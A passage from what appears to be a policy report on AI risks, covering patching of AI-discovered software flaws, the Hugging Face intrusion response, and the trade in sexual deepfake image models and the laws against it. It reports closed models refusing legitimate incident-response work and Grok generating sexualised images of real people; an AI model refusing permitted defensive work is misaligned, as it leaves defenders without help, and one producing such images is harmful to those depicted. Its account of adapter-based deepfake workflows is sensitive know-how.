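The most relevant date for the buffer is late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. About a week later, the dashboard showed 421 fixes out of 26,153 findings. The partners had probably fixed thousands more in their own products, but most of the open-source findings had not reached a maintainer.

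### From discovery to installation

A fix protects nobody until people install it, and neither of Anthropic's counts covers installation. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days after disclosure to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch other flaws. The data cover flaws disclosed in the two years before February 2026, so they show the pace of patching before the recent surge.

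Writing the fix can be much quicker. Anthropic's May update gives an average of two weeks for a serious flaw. That figure is probably too low, because maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws by then, and the harder ones may have been among those still unfixed.

Suppose a closed model gains the ability to find a certain flaw at month 0. A defender with early access finds the flaw after one month and takes another month to check and report it. The maintainer publishes the flaw and the fix together, and organisations then take the median 107 days (3.5 months) to install the fix.

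| Assumptions | Fix available | Median installation |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer takes two weeks | Month 2.5 | Month 6 |
| Maintainer takes 30 days | Month 3 | Month 6.5 |
| Maintainer takes 90 days | Month 5 | Month 8.5 |
| Maintainer takes two weeks, and installation takes 30 days | Month 2.5 | Month 3.5 |

If a comparable open model appears at month 4, only the last case is in time. If it appears at month 7, the first two are also in time, but about half the systems would still be unpatched shortly before attackers get the model. Faster installation helps most in this example, saving two and a half months, while cutting the maintainer's time from 90 days to 30 saves two.

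Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, by comparing the old code with the new. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) examined 332 flaws that attackers had used, 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. Most flaws are never attacked and so do not appear in such a sample, but 87 days is far too slow for those that are. Finding flaws faster can therefore increase the danger to organisations that install fixes late.

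Waiting is also risky. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. From January 2027, the company will normally give maintainers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw, down from 90. It will allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and plans to include a suggested fix with its reports where possible.

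The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. Otherwise, publishing it before a fix exists tells them about a flaw they probably would not have found. Anthropic gives no figures for how often others independently find the same flaws, but Garrity found 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, defenders had almost no time to respond to two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, because word of them leaked before a fix was ready. The flaws, which researchers had discovered using AI and which were nicknamed PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in.

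Attackers had already started when the PHP team released its fixes on 21 October. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Amazon's finding of an attempt on 17 October against one of its decoy systems, which record attacks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a suspicious request that reached OffSeq's decoys about 16 hours before the fixes.

The response was unusually fast. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of successful attacks on real sites.

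This is encouraging, but it is hard to know why the damage stayed small. Quick patching and closed sites may have prevented attacks, or the flaws may have been difficult to exploit. OffSeq saw attempts from only nine internet addresses in its first two days of observation. Daily counts of the servers that still had the flaws would help separate these explanations.

The flaws in this emergency were also easier to patch than most, because they made headlines and one team could supply the fix for a huge number of sites. Even so, the official releases covered only PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, while the flaws went back to version 5.4. Owners of sites running older versions had to upgrade or find a separately adapted fix. Organisations also cannot take their websites offline for each of the thousands of flaws that AI now finds.

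### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact ones. But the total is large, and by early November VulnCheck had counted 93,450 flaws published in 2026.

Even a small share of a large total can be a lot of flaws. If attackers used 1% of the 93,450, that would be about 930. If the yearly total then doubled and the share stayed the same, attackers would be using twice as many flaws, and the danger could grow. Counts of the flaws attackers use also miss attacks that nobody has detected.

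Tsarfaty and Begam recommend that defenders decide which flaws to fix first by how likely attackers are to use each one, how exposed the affected system is and how far the damage could spread. This would make the surge more manageable, but it depends on predicting what attackers will do, and AI may make it worthwhile for them to use flaws they once ignored.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, or 0.45%. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger, but a project that gets flaws fixed before attackers learn of them should produce the same result. Two cases are also too few to give a reliable rate.

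### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Early access to a closed model is little use to a defender if the model refuses to help. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The intruders then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend.

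Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion. The closed models refused to help the staff investigate because the work involved giving them large numbers of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Because they ran the model on their own machines, no stolen credentials or attack data left the company. A closed service could not have kept this data inside the company, even if it had agreed to help.

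The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a real defender, and that an open model can be useful without being the best available. GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by months in AISI's tests, but reading and sorting a record of an attack may take less skill than carrying one out.

The incident does not show how much harm the open model prevented. The staff had already detected the intrusion before they used GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face does not say what would have happened if the analysis had been slower. One case also cannot show how often defenders meet such refusals, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. GLM-5.2 was useful because it handled attack code without refusing and ran without outside monitoring, which would also make it useful to a criminal.

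Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it specialises in AI and had the staff and hardware to start running a very large model during an emergency. A hospital or small business might have had neither. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

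Anthropic had already begun a programme that relaxes some safeguards for security professionals it has approved in advance. In October it merged that programme with Glasswing into three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The arrangement could give more defenders a strong model without giving it to everyone, but only if those defenders apply before they need it and are willing to send sensitive data to an outside company.

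## Deepfake image models and the sites that share them

Open image models have made it much easier to produce sexual deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic sexual images of real people. Someone whose photographs are online can do little to prevent this, whereas a company can repair its software before attackers exploit a flaw. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, and sexual deepfakes are the clearest exception. Governments have responded with criminal laws and takedown requirements, but the main site for these models deleted them in 2025 largely because of pressure from payment companies.

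### How the trade works

An open image model such as Stable Diffusion can easily produce sexual images, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that it is worse at depicting a particular named person. People who modify the model make up for this with LoRA adapters, which are small add-on files. Once someone has trained an adapter on photographs of one person, anyone who downloads it can make new pictures of that person.

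Other adapters depict sexual poses and acts. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* describes how people could combine these with adapters that depict real people. Each file might look acceptable by itself, which made the trade hard to police.

Much of it took place on Civitai, a site for sharing image models that had about 3 million registered users by late 2024. Civitai also let people offer payment for a model or image they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% were for adapters, which others could reuse. The requests included 323 to depict real people, including 289 to depict women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, though a buyer could later use an innocent-looking adapter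 to make sexual images. Payments were small, averaging about $6 for adult content. Civitai banned requests to depict real people in August 2024, but they continued.

This harm is well documented partly because people share these models openly. Uploaders usually name the person an adapter depicts, and the site shows how often it has been downloaded. Hackers' use of models is harder to document because they have no reason to publish the ones they use.

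Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 files they classified as sexual deepfakes from a 4chan message board over 41 days in early 2026. Detection software attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion models and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open video model. The software makes mistakes, but these shares are large enough to suggest that open models are a major source. Casper and colleagues add that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

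Wan's developers say they removed inappropriate material from its training data, but people have fine-tuned the model to produce sexual content. Filtering training data is a weaker safeguard against sexual content than against biological weapons because anyone can find pornography to train on.

### What "Deepfakes on Demand" counted

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) give the most detailed count from before Civitai's ban. They used Civitai's public data service to list every model its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that these models were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. The list had 34,439 models, 80% of them tagged as LoRA adapters. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022.

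The models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while almost half had uploaded only one. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Hawkins and colleagues then examined 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open image model. They left out rarely downloaded models and labelled the rest by hand from their names and descriptions. Just over 2,000 depicted real people, 96% of them women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December deepfakes made up 44.3% of new Flux adapters on Civitai.

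Many of the models seemed intended for sexual images. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and some models were described as trained on explicit pictures. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but its rules did not clearly forbid models that could produce them. An uploader could therefore advertise a model with pictures of the person clothed, and people who downloaded it could use it to make sexual ones.

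The download total averages about 433 per model, but it doesn't show how many people were involved, since one person may download hundreds of models. It also doesn't show how many images people made, since some may never have used the files and others may have made thousands of images with a single one. Nothing in the total shows whether the images were sexual or whether anyone shared them. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, so they could not test what the models produced. Their count also leaves out private models.

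### Civitai's ban

Payment companies had been pressing Civitai for some time, and in April 2025 the site responded by banning several kinds of adult content, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people from earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find.

They did not stop Civitai from losing its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site could not take card payments from 23 May. The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove all models and images of real people. Civitai described this as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment partners, so the ban was partly an attempt to find a new processor. It also mentioned the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American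 law on intimate images that President Trump had signed that week, so there is no way to tell how much of the decision was due to the payment companies alone.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to figures from the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That total is broadly consistent with the earlier count of 34,439, because people were adding almost 2,400 such models a month by the end of 2024.

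### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their work. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save as many models as they could and repost them on Hugging Face. They gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" and set up a separate website for finding them. By July 2025, a 404 Media reporter working from Wagner and Cetinic's list had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

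That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The share that survived must be higher, since people also kept private copies and used other sites. But thousands of models became harder to find, because searching for the person's name on Hugging Face no longer led to them. In late 2024, Hawkins and colleagues had found almost 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face. The increase was probably real, though their search would have missed models with generic names.

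Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would remove the models. 404 Media found nothing in the site's rules that explicitly forbade models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the consent of the people represented.

Many of Civitai's users had moved to another site, Tensor.Art, which came under the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July. In this case, the payment companies had leverage over the new site as well.

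*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) measured what was still available a year after the ban by searching eight sites for image models openly advertised for purposes that major hosts prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947. Most were for pornography, and many copied fictional characters without permission. Only 935 depicted real people, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 such models on Civitai alone, so openly advertised deepfake models may have become much rarer. The two studies can't show how large any drop was, because *Monet* used a limited set of keywords and would have missed models with disguised names.

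One of the eight sites was an archive that lists models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules. Of its 8,318 models in the study, 997 (12%) were still available through the archive after being removed from Civitai. The 12% is a share of the archive's models in the study, so it does not show what fraction of the models Civitai removed remained available. Some of the 997 models do not depict real people.

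Wang and colleagues found that 79% of the studied models that the archive added in April 2025 arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Users may have been reacting to the new rules, or the archive may have imported a large batch for unrelated reasons. The number of new models of these kinds on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern among sexual models that 4chan users recommended to each other. Almost all the links led to a single archive, which the researchers chose not to name. The original host had deleted 63% of the models there at least once. This figure is also weak evidence of how many models disappeared for good, because people looking for banned models tend to share links that still work. But it does show that deletion by the original host often fails to stop determined users.

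### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was a large site for sharing sexual deepfakes and discussing how to make them. It grew out of Reddit's 2018 ban of the platform's main deepfake forum, opening a week later. On 5 May 2025 it was offline. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes the site's notice, which said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the site had lost data. The notice did not name the provider or say why it had left.

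A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. Because the two events were too close in time to separate, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied them together in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, asking whether deepfake activity on three other forums fell or rose.

They used a method called synthetic control. For each forum section devoted to deepfakes, they combined the activity of other pornographic sections on the same site into an estimate of what would have happened without the two events:

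gap in week t = Yₜ − (w₁X₁ₜ + w₂X₂ₜ + … + w_J X_Jₜ)

Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, and each X is the number in one of J other sections. The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the weighted sum of the other sections matched the deepfake section as closely as possible before 28 April 2025. If Y is higher than the weighted sum afterwards, the deepfake section had more posts than expected.

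To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected. A result ranks first out of 27 if the deepfake section departed from its estimate more than any of the 26 ordinary sections did from theirs, relative to how well each estimate had fitted beforehand.

| Forum section | Average gap in weekly posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
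| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The number of newly active contributors also rose on Website A and in Website B's AI section. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes, often of wives, colleagues or classmates.

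These results are good evidence that the closure and the new law did not quickly reduce activity on other forums, but weaker evidence that the two events caused the increase. Activity on Website A started to rise in March, before either event. 4chan was offline for much of April after an incident, which complicates the comparison there, and with only ten sections, a section could rank first by chance one time in ten.

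AI tools also improved during 2025. Better tools would increase posts in the deepfake sections but have little effect on ordinary pornography, so what looks like displacement under this method could be the result of technical progress. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also could not tell whether the new contributors had come from MrDeepfakes. Their data end in September 2025, before the Act's removal duties applied to websites.

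None of these studies measured how many people became victims before and after the changes. Counting posts is an imperfect substitute, since one post may contain hundreds of images of one woman or a single request that nobody fulfils. Repeating the same survey every year would help more than another count of files.

### Payment companies as a chokepoint

Payment companies can act much faster than legislatures. Civitai went from its first restrictions to a complete ban on depictions of real people in about a month, and the ban applied to users in every country. A prosecutor would have had to identify thousands of uploaders, many of them abroad.

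But payment companies have this power only over sites that need card payments. 4chan users make deepfakes for each other for free, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that sites sometimes turn to cryptocurrency when card companies stop serving them. Pressure on Civitai may therefore have moved some of the trade to places where payment companies have less influence.

Payment companies are also accountable to almost nobody for these decisions. People whose lawful work is removed because of a card processor's demands have no court-like process for challenging them, and victims have no right to make the processor act. Processors may also apply their rules inconsistently. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe refused to serve the lawful adult industry while handling payments for sites that produced sexual deepfakes.

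Civitai's ban covered every depiction of a real person, even innocent ones. It excluded fan art of Indiana Jones because Harrison Ford played him. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people could have used them for satire. An exception for people who consent would be fairer, and Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, but this is difficult. In one paid request that Ghosh and colleagues studied, a user said the woman pictured was his wife, but only after others questioned the request, and nobody could check with her.

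Removing adapters also protects celebrities more than other people, because adapters are most useful for depicting people with many photographs online. Newer tools can produce a sexual image or video from a single photograph, and Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the deepfakes in their collection depicted people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies put the figure at 4.7%, partly because MrDeepfakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities. The software that sorted the images was right in 88% of test cases. Even if the true share is somewhat lower, many victims would gain little from a ban on models named after famous people.

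Hosts could still do more with the models they store. Wang and colleagues studied an archive that kept many of its files on Hugging Face, and they traced 3,820 files there to just 424 accounts. Civitai publishes a digital fingerprint for each model, which let 404 Media's reporter match deleted models to their copies. If hosts shared the fingerprints of models they had removed, they could automatically block exact copies, but not altered ones.

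Checking models before publication would probably achieve more than removing them afterward, because nobody can delete the copies that others have already downloaded. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for realistic depictions of children. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models they studied on two commercial services that run models for their customers. Removing a model from such a service cuts off customers who lack the hardware or skill to run it themselves.

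## Laws against sexual deepfakes and nudification tools

Payment companies can push a site such as Civitai into deleting models, but they cannot punish an offender or give a victim a right to have an image removed. Governments have passed laws for those purposes, and some of the newest also cover nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. A law can be aimed at four different acts:

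| Target | Examples | Does it matter whether someone modified the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image | British creation offence, EU ban on using AI for this purpose | No |
| Sharing it | US Take It Down Act, British sharing offence | No |
| Hosting it | 48-hour removal duties in the US and UK | No |
| Supplying the tool | EU ban on nudification systems, British tool offences | Often, because modification can decide who the supplier is and what the tool is for |

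Laws on making, sharing and hosting sexual deepfakes apply whether an image came from a modified open model, a closed chatbot or Photoshop, so they do not need updating when a new model appears. But they take effect only after someone has made an image, and usually after the victim has found it. A law against nudification tools can apply earlier, though lawmakers then have to distinguish the tools they want to ban from general image software.

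### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning software-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The definition excludes obviously artificial images, even humiliating ones.

When the forgery depicts an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

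- the person had not willingly exposed in public what the image shows
- the image is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. Making one and keeping it private is not a crime under this Act, and neither is supplying the software.

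Since 19 May 2026, sites and apps that mainly carry users' content have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. The duty covers images, so it probably does not require a site to delete an adapter that can produce them.

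In April 2026, federal prosecutors in Ohio announced what they called the first conviction under the Act. The defendant pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and publishing forgeries. Cases like this are the easiest to bring, since a stalker often knows the victim and leaves a trail of messages. They show that prosecutors can use the offence, but not that it deters people who post anonymously.

### Grok and the advantage of a known provider

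Closed models can cause the same harm. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) attributes the problem to an update of Grok's image-editing tools. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Users didn't need to download a model, train an adapter or own a powerful computer, and Grok could post the images directly on X.

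The authorities reacted quickly because they knew whom to contact. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. By mid-January, X had limited image generation to paying users and announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The operator of a closed model can make such a change for all users at once, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

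That advantage depends on a provider willing to act or a regulator able to force it to. Tech Policy Press's *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* found that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes of famous women while the EU was negotiating its ban. It also quotes Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that most providers already had measures against such images, so they would face little extra cost. Grok's provider had the same technical means as its competitors, so the scandal happened largely because it did not use them.

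### British offences

England and Wales have gone further than the United States by making it a crime even to create a sexual deepfake. Sharing an intimate image without consent has been an offence there since January 2024, even if the image only appears to show the victim, and prosecutors need not prove that the offender meant to cause distress. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. Making indecent images of children, including artificial images, was already illegal.

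Parliament passed the 2025 Act in June, but the creation offence took effect only on 6 February 2026, after the Grok scandal had made the delay embarrassing. The offence covers cases that a ban on sharing misses, such as when a victim learns that a colleague has made images of her but has not yet shown them to anyone. It is harder to enforce than a ban on sharing, however, because police will rarely find a private image unless someone reports it or they search a device for another reason.

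The government targeted tools through a separate bill, the Crime and Policing Bill. It proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and in December 2025 it announced that it would also ban nudification tools. Parliament passed the bill in 2026, but, as with the creation offence, passage alone does not bring an offence into force.

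The offence on child abuse tools covers things "made or adapted" for that purpose, including electronic information, and this wording fits open models well. Someone who fine-tunes a lawful image model on abuse material has adapted it, and the adapter file alone seems to qualify even if it cannot run without the original model. The original developer made the model for another purpose, so would not normally commit the offence.

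New American and British rules require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*, 2026).

### What the EU ban prohibits

EU law used to deal with deepfakes indirectly, as matters of privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026). The Grok scandal led to pressure for a direct ban. The European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek one, and Eunews reports that two of its committees backed the proposal on 18 March by 101 votes to 9. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the ban became part of the AI Act in July. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

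The text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It prohibits supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. For suppliers, the ban applies in two situations:

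1. Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The first situation covers nudification sites, and the second can cover a general chatbot or image generator, even if its provider never wanted it used this way.

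The ban excludes cartoonish pictures, medical uses and images in which the intimate parts stay covered. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the ban does not cover much of the abuse that led to it, although privacy law or national criminal law may.

Using a system is illegal only if the user's purpose is to make the prohibited material, so accidental results don't count. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) interprets the ban as applying to private individuals too. That is doubtful, because the new clause applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses a nudification tool on a classmate's photograph at home would then be subject to national criminal law, not the AI Act.

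National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover. The higher figure normally applies, but Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which may not deter a profitable business that expects to escape detection for years.

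### How the ban treats a model that people can adapt

The AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited systems. But open models are rarely released as finished nudification tools. A developer publishes the weights, someone else trains an adapter, and a third person may build a website that uses both.

The website is the simplest case because its operator offers a system whose purpose is to undress people. The operator is responsible whether the model behind the site is open, closed or modified. Responsibility is also fairly clear for someone who modifies a model and offers a complete system. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. No computing threshold applies, unlike under the Commission's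 one-third rule for general-purpose models, so fine-tuning that costs a few dollars can be enough.

Alexandersson thinks it is not obvious that the ban covers distributing weights alone, because it applies to AI "systems" and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system. If it doesn't, someone could publish an adapter made for undressing people and leave others to connect it to a model. The British phrase "made or adapted" deals with this better.

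The original developer's responsibility depends largely on what "significant technical modification" means. Early versions of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked sexual images, but users could switch it off by changing a line of code, which hardly anyone would call significant. Training a new adapter on hundreds of pictures probably is significant. Downloading an adapter that someone else has trained is harder to classify, because it changes the model's behaviour a lot but takes the user only a few clicks. The original developer could be responsible for failing to anticipate popular adapters if regulators judge by the user's effort, but probably not if they judge by the technical change.

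The Regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards for developers, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and using filters and monitoring. Only the data cleaning and refusal training stay with published weights. The introduction also says that corrective measures after misuse should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, for example as open source. A developer that cannot recall its model should therefore not be required to do so. According to Köver, the organisation AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding open developers liable for every misuse by others would hamper research and strengthen the largest companies.

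This division seems fair, since the developer must deal with misuse that an ordinary user could achieve and the modifier must answer for deliberate changes. But it gives limited protection. The developers of the video model Wan filtered its training data and may well have met the new law's standard of reasonable measures, yet people still fine-tuned the model for sexual content.

Many tools can undress people in images without being modified. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site undressed a woman after a plain request. Only 3% of a wider set had any moderation. Tools like these are the clearest candidates for enforcement under the second part of the ban. The Commission could use its draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, to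 say when modification becomes significant and whether hosting sites count as suppliers.

### The first days of the EU ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The tenth, subject to Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model family from Alibaba.

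Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person and six showed a nude result, all without payment. The test does not prove a violation, since the ban protects only identifiable people. The sites' handling of consent is stronger evidence against them. The EU requires tools made for intimate images to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent, but these sites mostly ask the user to tick a box.

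Regulators would face the same difficulty, because a proper test needs a real person's photograph. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for testing with images donated by volunteers. The Regulation already accepts legitimate testing for child abuse material where national law provides a defence.

One day is too short to judge the ban, but countries' preparations were uneven. The Austrian Green party pointed out that Austria had not yet named a responsible authority (Grüne, 2026). Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, had set up its AI Office only five months earlier. Germany's responsible agency had received more than 40 new posts, but these cover all its work under the AI Act.

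### Enforcement figures and harm figures

San Francisco's August 2024 lawsuit has the longest track record of any case against nudification tools. It targeted the operators of 16 sites that had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer open to people in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. That is a good result for a city using ordinary business law against partly anonymous foreign operators.

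The site closures are not evidence that fewer people used nudification tools. The 16 sites averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, while the ten sites in Mantzarlis' analysis received more than 38 million in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different sites and a visit does not always produce an image. But it gives no sign that demand has collapsed, and it suggests that other sites replaced those that closed.

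The available figures measure quite different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ten of 16 sites offline or closed to Californians | Enforcement |
| First conviction under the Take It Down Act | Enforcement |
| Nine of ten leading sites reachable on 2 December 2026 | Availability of tools |
| 38 million visits in October 2026 | Demand, an indirect sign of harm |
| 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse found in 2025 | Harmful material, but also how hard people searched |
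| 2.2% of adults in a ten-country survey reporting that they were victims | Harm |

The video count comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed. It found 13 such videos in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but an increase of more than 260 times is too large for that to be the main reason. Video models improved greatly in 2025, and offenders evidently adopted them. The count does not show how many videos there would have been without the existing laws, which already prohibited this material almost everywhere.

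Surveys come closest to measuring harm because they can reach victims who never contact the police or a website. Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes of them. The child protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about 6% said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. The true figures may be higher because people can be victims without knowing it. Both surveys predate the newest laws, so they can only serve as a baseline for measuring the laws' effect.

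Counts of victims can mix several kinds of exposure. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes. Of those 50, 46 were women, or about one in six of the Parliament's female members. But they found manipulated images still online for only eight members. For 22, they found pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. Other cases were search results left over from deleted pages or seized domains. All of these can distress the person named, but removing an image and removing an old search result are different tasks, and a single total doesn't show whether either is succeeding.

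### Wrongful removal

Civil liberties groups object that the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline will make sites remove lawful material. A site that ignores a valid removal request risks an FTC penalty, while the Act protects a site that removes too much in good faith. Unlike American copyright law, the Act does not give the person who posted an image a procedure for contesting its removal. Someone could misuse requests to take down journalism, consensual adult work or merely embarrassing pictures. Small sites, which have few staff to examine requests, are the most likely to delete material without checking.

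Supporters can answer that the Act covers a narrow class of images and that delay is harmful. A site can restore a lawful picture after a week, but it cannot retrieve copies of an intimate one that have spread in the meantime. This justifies fast removal but does not justify denying an appeal. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and add a right to contest the decision afterwards, with penalties for knowingly false requests. Published counts of the requests that sites receive, grant and later reverse would show how common wrongful removals are.

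### Anonymous offenders and foreign sites

Criminal law works only against people whom the police can identify. Many deepfake forums are anonymous, and an image made on someone's own computer leaves no record with a provider. However, victims often know the anonymous offender, as with the 4chan users who requested deepfakes of their wives, colleagues or classmates, and the source photograph or the audience may help police identify a suspect. Where police cannot identify the offender, requiring the host to remove the image is more useful, since a site can do this without knowing who made it.

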